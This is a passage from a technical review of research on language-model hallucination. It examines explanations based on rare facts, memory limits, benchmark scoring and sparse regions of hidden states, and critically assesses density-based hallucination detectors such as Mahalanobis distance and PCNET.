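Miao and Kearns then further trained (fine-tuned) T5 and GPT-2, two older families of transformers, on 10,000 invented biographies. The share of biographies the models saw only once ranged from 15.5% to 99.8%, and the models fabricated less when that share was lower.

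They also tested how calibration affects hallucination by deliberately making calibration worse. In T5-Small, repeating a random 5% of the examples ten times late in training cut the hallucination rate by about 40%, even though the share of facts seen once in the original data stayed the same. In the GPT-2 models, late repetition increased hallucination, while early repetition reduced it by 8 to 10%.

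The 40% figure applies only to biographies that the model writes freely, where it can avoid errors by favouring the people it describes most accurately. When the researchers asked about particular people, accuracy was roughly the same as before the change, so someone who asks a chatbot about an obscure politician would probably see little benefit.

### Tests that reward guessing

Developers train models further after pretraining, partly to reduce fabrication, so the bound doesn't explain why finished chatbots still fabricate. Kalai and colleagues blame the way the field scores its models. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention, so a guess with probability $p$ of being right earns $p$ points on average. Even guessing a birthday at random, with a 1 in 365 chance of being right, scores higher on average than saying "I don't know". Abstaining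 earned nothing in nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined.

In the *Nature* version, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) compare two models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost all of them and got more than three-quarters wrong. GPT-5-mini made far fewer errors because it often abstained, but its accuracy was slightly lower.

The researchers also tried a simple remedy on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model answered a question twice, judged whether its two answers were consistent, and abstained if they weren't. All four models gave fewer wrong answers, but they also gave fewer right ones, which could give a developer who wants a high accuracy score a reason not to use the method.

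Their proposed solution is to penalise errors and state the penalty in the question. If a right answer earns 1 point, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer $-t/(1-t)$, answering is worthwhile only when

$$p-(1-p)\frac{t}{1-t}>0,\quad\text{which means}\quad p>t$$

For $t=0.75$, a wrong answer loses 3 points. A model that is 50% sure would lose a point on average by answering, so it should abstain. The net score in AA-Omniscience subtracts one point for each error, so guessing raises the expected score when the model is more than 50% sure.

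This argument applies mainly to rare facts, because a model is likely to be unsure of them. The experiments show that ordinary scoring penalises caution, but not how much of the fabrication in current models is due to that scoring. Measuring that would require training otherwise similar models under different scoring rules.

### When memory runs short

The singleton bound is about facts that the training text never supplied. Guo and Li (2026), in *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality*, consider what should be an easier case. The training data include every fact in a finite set and contain no errors, and the model can treat everything outside the set as false. The model must give each plausible statement a confidence between 0 and 1 that it belongs to the set, a task computer scientists call *membership testing*. The only difficulty is that the model doesn't have enough memory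 to store every fact in full.

Suppose a model has learned many people's names but has only 3 bits of memory for each birthday. Three bits are too few to identify one of 365 dates, but they can store one of eight codes. We assign each date one of these codes at random, and the model stores the code for each person's birthday. To check whether someone was born on 4 January, the model compares the code for 4 January with the one stored for that person. The right date always matches, but so do about 45 of the 364 wrong ones.

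How confident should the model be when the codes match? Suppose half of the statements in its training are true and half are random false ones. All of the true statements match and one in eight of the false ones do, so the best confidence is

$$\frac{1/2}{1/2+(1/2)(1/8)}=\frac{8}{9}\approx0.89$$

The model should give a confidence of 0.89 to the right date and to about 45 wrong dates, and 0 to all the others. Lowering its confidence in the matching dates would make its training score worse. Accepting only high-confidence statements would not filter out the errors, because the true date has the same confidence as the false ones.

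Guo and Li prove that this pattern is optimal in general when true facts are a tiny fraction of all plausible statements. They measure errors by the logarithmic loss that is standard in training. For a given level of loss, the strategy that needs the least memory gives every fact the same high confidence $x^*$. It gives the same $x^*$ to a fraction $q^*$ of the false statements, and 0 to the rest. The memory required per fact is

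$$\log_2\frac{1}{q^*}\ \text{bits}$$

With 3 bits, $q^*$ is 1/8, as in the example. Each extra bit halves it, but no finite amount of memory brings it to zero. Other strategies, such as forgetting some facts or being moderately unsure about everything, need more memory to reach the same loss. If we look only at which statements the model accepts, without more memory it can accept fewer false ones only by rejecting more true ones.

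In this framework, if an obscure person's birthday never appeared in training, every date for that person counts as a false statement, including the correct one. The model may give some of these dates the same confidence as a well-known fact, which could explain high-confidence confabulation. The singleton bound doesn't explain it, because a model that draws a date at random gives each date a low probability.

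Guo and Li tested the theory by training small transformers to recognise 15,145 strings of 15 random letters and reject all others. As predicted, the models gave some false strings as much confidence as true ones. When they gave the true strings more weight in training, the models recognised more of them and also accepted more false ones. A model with about one parameter per string used about 12% more memory than the theoretical minimum for its error rates.

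They also fine-tuned Qwen3.5-2B, a model with 2 billion parameters, on 10,000 random 13-digit numbers or 10,000 real ISBNs, the numbers that identify books. The twelve runs were 14 to 22% above the theoretical minimum. Pretraining helped the model learn faster but didn't noticeably improve the trade-off between memory and error.

Guo and Li argue that even a model with billions of parameters can run short of memory for arbitrary facts, because they compete for it with grammar, reasoning and other regular knowledge, which helps far more with predicting text. In the fine-tuning runs, the model stored only about 0.17 to 0.27 bits per trained parameter, compared with almost 2 in the small transformers. The experiments covered yes-or-no judgements on strings of letters or digits, so we don't know how much of the confabulation in ordinary answers comes from limited memory.

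### Teaching a model new facts

Results are mixed on whether teaching a model more facts reduces fabrication, as it should if missing facts are the cause. In pretraining experiments by Zucchet and colleagues, the model became overconfident about unknown people once it had learned to recall known ones. According to Miao and Kearns, recall in those experiments began sooner when some people appeared in the training data much more often than others. So repeating a few facts many times may help a model learn to recall facts in general.

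Two experiments from 2024 raised doubts about adding facts by fine-tuning. Kang, Wallace and colleagues found that fine-tuning on unfamiliar material increased hallucination, as Miao and Kearns report. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues found that fine-tuning on new information could reduce hallucination at first and then increase it, according to Kalai and colleagues. One plausible reason is that training a model on answers it has no basis for teaches it to answer without one.

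Miao and Kearns' later results suggest that repetition matters too, because their models fabricated less when fewer of the new biographies appeared only once. Guo and Li even see a case for more fine-tuning on arbitrary facts, since it tends to increase the memory a model uses for them. The findings could all be correct if fine-tuning improves recall of the facts it repeats while making the model more likely to guess about others.

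### Rarity without regions

None of this evidence depends on where hidden states lie. Kalai and colleagues' proof would also apply to a model with no layers or vectors, and Guo and Li's proof uses only the amount of memory. Miao and Kearns' bigram models are tables of counts with no hidden states, yet they produced more false records as more of the facts in their training data appeared only once.

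The evidence supports the first part of the sparse-region explanation, that a model is more likely to get a fact wrong when the fact is rare or absent in the training text. The second part, that the hidden states for a question about such a fact lie in a low-density region, remains untested because none of these researchers measured distances between hidden states. Rarity could produce false answers even if the hidden states don't lie in such a region.

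Kalai and colleagues treat missing facts and unusual questions as separate causes of error. Their example of an unusual question is whether a pound of feathers or a pound of lead is heavier, which a model may get wrong even though the answer follows from the wording. A question about an obscure person's birthday has an ordinary form, but the model may lack the fact.

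## What do models produce from regions that training rarely or never reached?

The studies of rare facts did not examine hidden states. Researchers have tested the sparse-region explanation more directly by putting several kinds of model into regions that training barely covered and looking at what they produce. The output usually stays fluent, but most of the inputs could not come from an ordinary question.

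### Holes in text autoencoders

A variational autoencoder can also generate text, using a decoder that turns each code into a sentence. During training, the decoder only receives codes close to those of the training sentences. These codes may not cover the prior evenly, so a code drawn from the prior can land in a gap where the decoder has had little training.

Li, Peng and Lin (2021), in *On the Latent Holes of VAEs for Text Generation*, searched for such gaps. They moved along straight paths through the latent space in tiny steps and decoded the code $z_i$ at each step into an output $x_i$. They then compared how far the output had moved with how far the code had moved:

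$$I(i)=\frac{D_{\text{output}}(x_i,x_{i+1})}{D_{\text{latent}}(z_i,z_{i+1})}$$

A code is in a hole if the ratio of output change to step size is above $Q_3+1.5\,(Q_3-Q_1)$, where $Q_1$ and $Q_3$ are the lower and upper quartiles of the ratios. If the quartiles are 1 and 2, the threshold is 3.5. A step of 0.01 that changes the output by 0.02 gives a ratio of 2, so the code is not in a hole. If the same step changes the output by 0.2, the ratio is 20 and the code is in a hole. A hole in this sense is a place where the output changes abruptly, not necessarily one with few training codes nearby.

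The search collected 10,000 holes for each of the 20 combinations of five autoencoder types and four datasets. Holes were widespread. In one run, the search found 200 of them on 85 paths, inside a box about 0.1 wide in a space more than 5 wide.

Li, Peng and Lin measured the quality of the text by its perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely words that a separate language model would be choosing between at each step. Lower perplexity means more natural text. Within each dataset, models with denser holes tended to produce text with higher perplexity, and the absolute rank correlation was at least 0.70. But each correlation is based on only five models, so a value of 0.70 could easily be chance.

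Sentences decoded from holes were mostly grammatical but often made no sense. For the basic autoencoder trained on Yelp reviews, these sentences had an average perplexity of 428, compared with 386 for codes just outside the holes and 18,241 for an untrained model given the same codes. In one model, a hole produced "the bridge was an old gentleman", while a nearby code produced "a married couple is resting". The untrained model produced strings of unrelated words.

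This is close to what the sparse-region explanation predicts, but the result doesn't automatically apply to today's language models. The autoencoders were small recurrent networks that compressed a whole sentence into 32 numbers. A code drawn at random from the prior could land in a hole, whereas a chatbot computes its hidden states from the prompt.

### The semantic void

Researchers can give a language model an input from an unfamiliar region by replacing a token's embedding with a vector they choose. In *Mapping the semantic void*, mwatkins (2023) did this with GPT-J, an open model with 50,257 token embeddings of 4,096 numbers each.

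The idea came from a spelling experiment that shifted a word's embedding in a particular direction. After a small shift, GPT-J still defined "hatred" as a strong feeling of dislike. After a much larger shift, it defined the word as "a person who is not a member of a particular group". Other words also ended up with similar definitions, whichever direction the shift took.

To map the effect, mwatkins chose 100 random points at each of 112 distances from the average token embedding, from about 0.02 to 22,000. Almost all real tokens lie between 0.9 and 1.1 from the average. mwatkins then had GPT-J complete a sentence that began with "A typical definition of", followed by an artificial token placed at one of the random points.

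At the average, the definition was "a person who is not a member of a group". Group membership also dominated at the distances where real tokens lie, along with power, states of being and the ability to do something. Further out, the definitions varied more and included religious groups, royalty, holes and small round objects. They varied most at distances of about 5 to 10. Beyond about 500, most were again about people in a group with something in common.

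In 2024, the same author repeated the experiment on fifteen other open models from the GPT-2, Pythia, OpenLLaMA, Mistral and StableLM series. Group membership was again the most common theme. Several models gave the same definition, a person "not a member of the Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints". At very large distances, five of the models produced nonsense.

### Is it the region or the missing word?

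The original post described the token embeddings as lying where two hollow shells overlap, one around the origin and one around the average embedding. Commenters pointed out that this is just how random points behave in many dimensions. Two random directions are almost at right angles, so Pythagoras' theorem predicts the distances. The average embedding is 1.718 from the origin and a typical token is about 1 from the average, so the token's distance from the origin and the distance between two tokens should be about

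$$\sqrt{1.718^2+1^2}\approx1.99\qquad\text{and}\qquad\sqrt{1^2+1^2}\approx1.41$$

The measured averages were about 2 and 1.419. By the same reasoning, a random point 1 away from the average is about 1.41 from almost every token, which is also the typical distance between two real words. GPT-J has no specific meaning for such a point, even though it doesn't look especially isolated.

Another commenter, Joseph Miller, objected that mwatkins had ignored layer normalisation. Each part of a layer works on a rescaled copy of the hidden state, so the length of an artificial embedding matters much less than its direction. This could explain why one theme dominates at huge distances. The attention and MLP parts add vectors of ordinary size, which barely change the direction of a hidden state thousands of units long, so the model's layers can do little to build a more specific meaning at that position.

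In reply, mwatkins reported a result that involves no artificial embeddings. When prompted to define an empty pair of quotation marks, GPT-J produced "A person who is a member of a group." Someone with access to the base version of GPT-4, before its chatbot training, found that it did the same. Two Pythia models produced the definition about Latter-day Saints for the empty quotation marks too.

Layer normalisation may still affect how the themes vary with distance, but the empty quotation marks show that a model can produce these themes without any unusual embedding. A simpler explanation is that the prompt contains no information about the word to be defined, so the model continues with something that fits many definitions, much as image classifiers produce default outputs for unfamiliar pictures.

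The effect of the prompt's wording supports this. When the prompt began "According to the dictionary", about 90% of the definitions closest to the average were "to be" or "to become" instead of anything about groups. If the region alone determined the answer, changing the words around the artificial token shouldn't have mattered so much.

The specific answers may partly come from how the program chose tokens. For the empty quotation marks, it always took the most likely token, a setting known as temperature 0, and a series of likely tokens can produce a strangely precise claim. For example, a definition can start vaguely with "a person who is not a member of the", and "Church" is a reasonable next word. After "Church of", only a few continuations are common, and one of them is "Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints".

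This also means that the definitions tell us little about token probability. The most likely token could have a probability of 0.9 or 0.01, and the text would look the same. *The Randomness Floor* (2026) defines a measure that would distinguish these cases, called entropic deviation. It compares the model's probabilities $P$ with a uniform distribution over all $V$ tokens:

$$ED=1-\frac{H(P)}{\ln V}$$

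where $H(P)$ is the entropy of the probabilities. It is 0 if every token is equally likely and 1 if a single token has all the probability. If GPT-J were evenly split between 100 tokens, each would have a probability of only 0.01, but the entropic deviation would still be about 0.57. A model can therefore have strong preferences about which words are suitable without being confident in any one of them.

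### Glitch tokens

Ordinary text can sometimes contain a token whose embedding is badly trained. Developers usually fix a model's vocabulary before training, so it may include tokens that hardly ever appear in the training text. The embeddings of these tokens stay close to their random starting values. People call such tokens *glitch tokens*, and a well-known example is "SolidGoldMagikarp".

Researchers found the first of these tokens by accident in early 2023, while grouping GPT-J's embeddings into clusters. Many had embeddings unusually close to the average, and others had embeddings unusually far from it. *Fishing for Magikarp* (Land and Bartolo, 2024) introduced a way to detect under-trained tokens automatically.

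When a user asked GPT-3 to repeat a glitch token, it often failed, and sometimes spelled out something else. ChatGPT had the same problem until an update in February 2023 mostly removed it. When asked to define glitch tokens, GPT-3 gave answers much like those from the semantic void. It defined "SolidGoldMagikarp" as "a person who is not a member of the dominant culture" and "inventoryQuantity" as a small, usually round ornament.

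Glitch tokens are the best natural example of what the sparse-region explanation describes, because they appear too rarely in training text for their embeddings to be trained well. However, confabulation usually involves a rare subject rather than a rare token, and the name of a rare subject normally consists of several common tokens with well-trained embeddings. Even "spotted salamander" takes five tokens, according to a comment on mwatkins's post.

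### Random vectors that improve the output

Random embeddings can even be useful. In *Continuous Context Sampling Allows Extending Diversity Boundaries of Large Language Models*, Bystroński, Han and colleagues (2026) used them to make Mistral-7B-Instruct give more varied answers to prompts with many good answers. They added random noise to a vector representing the prompt, and a small trained network (a projector) converted the result into an extra token embedding for Mistral.

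With fixed vectors, 15 answers to a prompt contained about four different ideas on average. With noise at the vectors' natural scale, they contained 10.67. The results hardly changed when the researchers increased the noise to about 2,000 times that scale. The answers contained 10.75 different ideas, and their average usefulness score went from 4.77 to 4.71.

Other parts of the method helped Mistral, so the results don't show that it can produce useful answers from any region of latent space. A different technique generated the first 30% of the answers, and Mistral rewrote its own answers afterwards to fit the task. Without the rewriting, the usefulness score at the natural scale fell to 4.00.

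When the researchers skipped the projector and inserted random vectors directly as embeddings, the number of different ideas fell to between 5.9 and 6.7. Bystroński and colleagues suggest that the projector may move strange vectors back into a region that Mistral can use, or that normalisation may cancel the effect of their size. If the projector does move them back, most of the noise never reached a region unfamiliar to Mistral. The score measures whether an answer is useful for an open-ended task, so we can't use it to judge whether Mistral would state false facts.

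### From noise to concepts

Suresh, Joseph and colleagues (2025), in *From Noise to Narrative*, looked inside models while they processed noise and scrambled inputs. They used sparse autoencoders, which approximate a hidden state $h$ as

$$h\approx b+\sum_i f_i(h)\,d_i$$

where $d_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, $f_i(h)\ge0$ is how active the feature is, and $b$ is a constant vector. Training rewards an accurate reconstruction and penalises activity. The paper treats the features as concepts.

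The only model given pure noise was a vision model, CLIP, which was trained on pairs of images and captions. The researchers fed it 1.3 million images of random pixels and trained a sparse autoencoder on the hidden states of each of its 12 layers. They then checked which of 50,000 real photographs activated each feature most. They called a feature interpretable if the labels of its top 16 photographs were similar in meaning (average cosine similarity above 0.75).

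Many features passed, although the sparse autoencoders had been trained only on noise. Middle-layer features responded to furry dogs or cheeseburgers, and last-layer features to sharks, elephants or jack-o'-lanterns. In a stricter test, the researchers added a feature's direction to the hidden states of 32 neutral photographs. For some features, this changed CLIP's label to the feature's concept in all 32. So the hidden states that noise produces vary along directions that CLIP also uses for real objects.

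This doesn't show that CLIP confidently recognises a shark in random pixels, because a feature can be slightly active without affecting the output. Random directions in a well-trained network might also pick out similar photographs. The features weren't very stable either. Two sets of sparse autoencoders trained on the same kind of noise shared 35% of their concepts in the first three layers, 14% in layers 5 and 6, and 25% in the deeper layers.

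For text, the researchers shuffled real passages instead of using noise. The model was Pythia-160m, a small language model with 12 layers, and the sparse autoencoders came from training on normal text. The effect was greatest at layer 9, where the number of active features rose as the researchers cut the text into smaller pieces:

| Text | Average active features at layer 9 |
|---|---|
| Original order | 67.6 |
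| Shuffled in chunks of 30 words | 71.4 |
| Shuffled in chunks of 10 words | 80.2 |
| Shuffled in chunks of 6 words | 91.5 |
| Shuffled in chunks of 2 words | 130.4 |
| Shuffled word by word | 149.0 |

Word-by-word shuffling added about 81 features, more than doubling the total. In the first three layers, the shuffling made almost no difference. Shuffling small patches of images had a similar but much weaker effect on CLIP, adding at most 38 features to about 966.

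Suresh and colleagues interpret this as "conceptual wandering", in which the model imposes structure that the input lacks. But the extra features might reflect the limits of the sparse autoencoder as much as what the model is doing. A sparse autoencoder trained on normal text learns to describe normal hidden states with few features, and it might need more for an unusual state because no small combination fits well.

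### Predicting and reducing hallucination

The next experiment tested whether active features predict hallucination. Gemma 2B-IT, a small chat model, summarised 1,006 ordinary articles, and another model scored each summary from 0 (faithful to the article) to 1 (hallucinated). The researchers then tried to predict this score from the features that the article had activated before Gemma started writing.

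At layer 11, the best of the five layers tested, the features explained about 27% of the variation in the scores ($R^2=0.271$) for articles not used to fit the prediction. They also predicted whether a summary would score above or below the median with 73.0% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. Features from layer 18 predicted the scores no better than chance.

These results show that an article's hidden states contain some information about how faithful the summary will be, which could be because some articles are harder to summarise. The prediction also depends on which features are active, while the shuffling experiment looked at how many were active. The paper links the number of active features directly to errors only for images, where that number predicted, with an AUROC of 0.648, whether CLIP would mislabel a photograph. For shuffled images, the AUROC was 0.613.

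A summary can also be unfaithful when the model has all the facts in front of it, so this experiment doesn't test confabulation in the causal sense. A test on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, comes closer. The features at layer 11 predicted wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.708. Comparing the wording of several sampled answers scored 0.689, but the difference is smaller than the variation between test runs. On CoQA, where the model answers questions about a passage, the features did much worse than comparing answers, scoring about 0.54 to its 0.66.

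Finally, the researchers tried to reduce hallucination by setting ten of the 16,384 features at layer 11 to zero while Gemma processed the article. They chose the ten that mattered most for the prediction. For the 252 articles with the worst original summaries, the average hallucination score fell from 0.91 to 0.72.

Such a fall would be impressive if those ten features in particular caused it, but the paper reports no comparison with ten random ones. The comparison matters because the researchers selected the worst quarter of the summaries, and scores close to 1 have little room to rise. Almost any change that made Gemma write a different summary could have lowered the average.

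The score is also imperfect. One of the improved examples is a summary of an article about a boy with cancer. The original summary only advised readers to stay positive and never give up hope, which was too vague but didn't invent any details about him. With the ten features switched off, Gemma described his illness and his Facebook page, and the score fell by 0.74.

### How these inputs differ from real questions

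These experiments support one step in the sparse-region explanation, that a model can keep writing fluently when its input is far from anything in training. They are weaker evidence about whether models abstain, because the semantic-void experiments used base models, which have had no further training to answer questions helpfully or to admit ignorance. A current chatbot might well reply that the word seems to be missing.

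The inputs are also very different from an ordinary question about an obscure person. No prompt can give GPT-J an embedding that isn't one of the 50,257 on its list, and people rarely ask questions with the words in random order.

The outputs also differ in how specific they are. When the input gave it no cues, GPT-J wrote definitions that could apply to almost anyone. A question about an unknown Irish politician's birthplace contains more cues, so a model that continues with whatever fits them could give a specific answer such as "Dublin".

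## Do fabricated answers show up as outliers among hidden states?

Noise, shuffled text and artificial embeddings are unusual by design. If the sparse-region explanation is right, ordinary questions about rare subjects should also produce isolated hidden states, and a model's invented answers to them should show up as outliers. Several research groups have used this idea to build detectors that measure how unusual an answer's hidden states are, and have checked whether the unusual states belong to false answers.

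These detectors test the second link of the explanation only indirectly, because they compare false answers with true ones rather than rare subjects with common ones. If every question in a test were about an obscure politician and all the hidden states were isolated, the explanation would be right about where the states lie, but distance couldn't separate the answers the model knew from the ones it invented. A detector can also succeed for an unrelated reason, such as false answers being longer. Still, if rare subjects lead to isolated states and isolated states lead to fabrication, the hidden states of false answers should on average lie further out across a varied set of questions.

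### Distance from a reference set

Vazhentsev and colleagues tested Mahalanobis distance on answers from Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B across eleven datasets, which included summaries, maths problems, exam questions and general-knowledge questions. They started with the usual approach, which averages the hidden states of all the tokens in an answer and measures how far that average is from a reference set. They tried plain, relative and robust versions of the distance. The robust version compresses the states into fewer dimensions and estimates their spread with a method that a few extreme states can't distort.

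To score each detector, they used the *prediction rejection ratio* (PRR). We discard answers one at a time, starting with the most suspicious, and record the average quality of those that remain. If $A$ is the average of these values over the whole process, then

$$\text{PRR}=\frac{A_{\text{detector}}-A_{\text{random}}}{A_{\text{perfect}}-A_{\text{random}}}$$

A perfect detector has a PRR of 1, and random discarding has a PRR of 0. Suppose there are two right answers and two wrong ones, and a detector discards them in the order wrong, right, wrong, right. The share of right answers among those left starts at 1/2, then goes to 2/3, 1/2 and 1, averaging 0.667. A perfect detector would average 0.792 and a random one 0.5, so the PRR is (0.667 − 0.5) / (0.792 − 0.5), or about 0.57.

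On most datasets, all three distances scored close to zero or below, so discarding the most isolated answers was about as useful as discarding answers at random. They scored higher only on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, where they still did no better than a very simple detector, the probability the model gave to its whole answer.

Averaging the states first may be one reason for the poor scores, because it can hide outliers. Suppose the reference states are centred on 0 with a variance of 1, and an answer has two tokens with states at 3 and −3. Their average is 0, so the answer's distance is 0. But each token has a squared distance of 9, so averaging the squared distances gives 9. Vazhentsev and colleagues therefore measured each token's distance separately and then averaged the distances. This worked better on every dataset except one of chat summaries, and the middle layers usually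 gave the best results.

The detector was also consistently better when the reference set contained only states from answers that met a standard of correctness. This restriction raised the PRR by 0.2 to 0.3 on TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions, and on a set of medical questions.

That improvement doesn't support the sparse-region explanation, because distance from good answers doesn't measure sparsity. The lower scores, obtained without the selection, are a fairer test of that explanation.

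### Combining the layers

No single layer was best for every dataset, so Vazhentsev and colleagues trained a linear regression to predict an answer's quality from its distances at all the layers. These distances tend to rise and fall together, so the method first condenses them into ten numbers. The combined score was often as good as the best single layer or better. In another version, the regression also used the probability of the whole answer. For Llama 3.1 8B, the PRR on five of the datasets was:

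| Dataset | Answer probability | Combined plain distance | Combined relative distance | Relative distance plus probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 0.687 | 0.293 | 0.394 | 0.702 |
| CoQA (questions about a passage) | 0.450 | 0.310 | 0.324 | 0.419 |
| TruthfulQA (misconceptions) | 0.277 | 0.230 | 0.251 | 0.353 |
| GSM8K (school maths) | 0.380 | 0.587 | 0.606 | 0.642 |
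| MMLU (multiple-choice exams) | 0.405 | 0.623 | 0.504 | 0.816 |

TriviaQA is the most relevant dataset here because the model has to answer from memory, so a wrong answer often means that it lacks the fact. Distance scored far lower than answer probability on TriviaQA, and adding distance to probability raised the score by only 0.015. The pattern was the same for Gemma 2 9B. Answer probability scored 0.772, while the combined distances scored 0.571 (plain) and 0.450 (relative). Adding relative distance to probability gave 0.790.

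Distance helped much more with maths and exam questions, where errors can have many causes besides a missing fact. MMLU covers many subjects, and a model is usually better at some than others. Hidden states also reflect the subject of a question, so the regression could have learned which subjects the model more often gets wrong. The experiment doesn't show whether distance also separates right from wrong answers within a subject.

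The regression also makes the combined scores harder to interpret as measures of isolation, because it can give a layer's distance a positive or negative weight, whichever fits the training answers. If wrong answers were unusually *close* to the centre at some layer, the regression could use that too. A high PRR therefore means that distances contain some information about correctness, but not necessarily that wrong answers are outliers.

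The method is much faster than methods that sample several answers. The versions that include answer probability added about 5 to 8% to the running time, compared with 315 to 700% for the sampling methods.

### Forty-six estimators compared

Agnimo, Korba and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?*, compared 46 ways of estimating a model's uncertainty. They tested three fairly old models (Mistral 7B and the 7-billion and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 Chat) on four tasks:

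- **PreciseWikiQA** has short factual questions based on Wikipedia pages. The researchers left out the responses in which a model abstained.
- **LongWiki** asks for long factual answers, which another model splits into claims and checks against Wikipedia.
- **NonExistentRefusal** asks about invented entities, and the right response is to reject the question.
- **RAGTruth** has summaries and answers based on supplied documents, in which human annotators marked every unsupported passage.

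Across the 12 combinations of task and model, plain and relative Mahalanobis distance were each among the five worst estimators in 10, and robust density estimation was among them in 7. Plain distance was outside the bottom five in only two combinations, so it must have been in the bottom five for at least one model on every task, including the questions about invented entities. The training text contains nothing about those entities, so if missing data led to isolated hidden states, we might expect distance to work well on those questions.

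Density-based estimators rank low, but they still seem to carry a weak signal about factual errors. Agnimo and colleagues grouped the estimators into six families, and on PreciseWikiQA all six, including the density-based one, had an average AUROC above 0.5. The questions have a similar form and short answers, and they fitted the reference distribution on 1,000 other questions from the same dataset, so unusual formatting is unlikely to explain the result.

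The estimators that best combined accuracy with consistency relied mostly on token probabilities. *Claim-conditioned probability* checks whether the likely alternatives to each token would change its meaning. It counts a split in probability between "Leeds" and "Cork" as uncertainty, but not a split between "big" and "large". Another estimator, CocoaMSP, combines the improbability of an answer with how much several sampled answers differ in meaning. The probability of the whole answer alone was about as accurate on average as these two, but its rank varied more.

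No estimator was reliable in every setting. Agnimo and colleagues compared rankings of the estimators using Kendall's tau, which is 1 if two rankings agree completely and around 0 if they are unrelated. For the same model on different tasks, tau averaged only 0.09 to 0.13. For different models on the same task, it averaged 0.71 on LongWiki and 0.66 on PreciseWikiQA, but only about 0.3 on the other two tasks. On RAGTruth, most estimators did little better than chance. One of the more stable findings was that the density scores performed poorly.

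Agnimo and colleagues suggest this is because a hallucinated answer comes from the same model as a correct one, so its hidden states need not be unusual. This is plausible, especially for an invented birthplace that follows the same sentence pattern as a real one. But the same model also produces states for scrambled text, so coming from the same model doesn't guarantee that a state is typical. The researchers mention other possible causes, including the choice of layer, the background texts and the way the method reduces the number of dimensions, but they didn't test which was responsible.

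### A detector that learns to create outliers

*Hallucination as an Anomaly* (Nielsen, Cunegatti and colleagues, 2026) reports much better results. Its detector, PCNET, uses a small neural network to compress the last token's hidden state, taken just before the readout, into 128 numbers. A *probabilistic circuit*, a model that builds a complicated probability distribution out of simple ones, then calculates the density at that point. PCNET flags an answer as a hallucination if the density is low.

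The researchers tested PCNET on four models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. Its AUROC was 0.95 to 0.98 on CoQA, 0.97 to 0.98 on SQuAD 2.0 (questions about passages, some of them unanswerable) and 0.91 to 0.98 on TriviaQA. It was lower on TruthfulQA, at 0.66 to 0.81. Nielsen and colleagues say that true answers cluster in dense regions and hallucinations fall outside them.

That is what the sparse-region explanation predicts, but PCNET's training largely builds it in. The training data contain 250 hidden states from true answers and 250 from hallucinated ones, and the training minimises

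$$\mathcal L=\alpha\,\mathbb E\big[-\log p(z^+)\big]+(1-\alpha)\,\mathbb E\big[\max\big(0,\ \gamma+\log p(z^-)-\log p(z^+)\big)\big]$$

Here $z^+$ and $z^-$ are the compressed states of true and hallucinated answers, $p$ is the density, $\alpha=0.8$ and $\gamma=5$. The first term raises the density around true answers. The second term penalises every hallucinated state whose density isn't low enough by comparison.

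For example, if the log density is −10 for a true answer and −12 for a hallucinated one, the penalty inside the second term is $5-12+10=3$. It reaches zero only when the hallucinated answer's log density falls to −15, where the density is $e^5$, or about 148, times higher for the true answer. PCNET therefore puts hallucinated answers in sparse regions because it is trained to do so.

The compression makes this easier because its weights are also trained. It can map true answers close together and hallucinated ones farther away, even if the two are thoroughly mixed in the model's own hidden states. Density depends on the coordinates, and this training produces coordinates that separate the labels.

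PCNET's accuracy on new questions shows that the hidden states contain something that distinguishes the two kinds of answer. But an ordinary classifier could use that information even if their densities didn't differ. HaloScope, a detector that extracts features from a model's hidden states, almost matched PCNET on Llama 3.1 8B, with AUROCs of 0.97 on CoQA, 0.97 on SQuAD and 0.95 on TriviaQA. To test whether hallucinated states are outliers, the researchers would need to fit the density without hallucinated answers. They varied the amount of training data and the size of the compressed state, but report no version without the second term.

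### Where the wrong answers came from

Another problem is that a language model would be unlikely to give the hallucinated answers that Nielsen and colleagues print from TriviaQA. In these examples, Henry VIII's second wife is "PARIS", the company that owns the carmaker Seat is "Borgia", and thalassophobia is a fear of "Jonathan Swift". They look like correct answers to other questions, though the paper doesn't explain how the researchers obtained them.

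The models may not have generated the correct answers either. The answers listed for Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B both give the county town of Mayo as "CASTLE BAR", with the same odd spacing and capitals. The paper also mentions the dataset's "stored answers" when describing a further experiment. If the researchers paired questions with stored answers and ran the text through each model, PCNET may mostly have learned to recognise answers unrelated to the question.

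That would be much easier than detecting confabulation, since an invented answer usually fits the question. It would also explain why 100 training examples were enough for an AUROC of 0.97 to 0.99 on CoQA, and why PCNET was least accurate on TruthfulQA, where the false answers are ones people find plausible. Nielsen and colleagues attribute the lower TruthfulQA scores to models absorbing these misconceptions deeply during pretraining, which is compatible with the first explanation.

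### Correcting an answer while the model writes it

PCNET can also intervene during generation. At each token, it calculates the negative log density $S$ of the current state and compares it with a threshold $\tau$. The strength of the intervention is $\beta=1/(1+e^{-(S-\tau)})$, which is close to 0 in dense regions and close to 1 in sparse ones. If $\beta$ is below 0.05, the model carries on as normal. Otherwise, the method looks at the eight most likely next tokens, works out the hidden state that each would lead to, and picks the token $c$ with the highest score:

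$$\text{score}(c)=\log P(c)-\beta\, S(c)$$

Suppose $\beta$ is 0.9. One token has a probability of 0.5 and leads to a state with $S=3$, while another has a probability of 0.3 and leads to a state with $S=1$. Their scores are $-0.69-2.7=-3.39$ and $-1.20-0.9=-2.10$, so the method picks the second token, which is less likely but leads to a denser region.

On TruthfulQA, a score for answers that are both true and informative rose from 0.50 to 0.78 for Qwen3 4B, 0.72 for Mistral 7B and 0.69 for Llama 3.1 8B. It stayed at 0.50 for Llama 3.2 1B. Five existing correction methods all did better when PCNET determined when to apply them than when they were applied at every token. Applying the new method at every token damaged 53.7% of the answers that had been right, while applying it only when PCNET flagged a problem preserved 79.3% of them.

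Some of the answers that the paper classifies as corrupted changed only in wording. In one example, the new answer still correctly says that Castlebar is the county town of Mayo. In another, the method did turn a right answer into a wrong one, replacing Kent with Hampshire as the county whose flag has a white horse on a red background.

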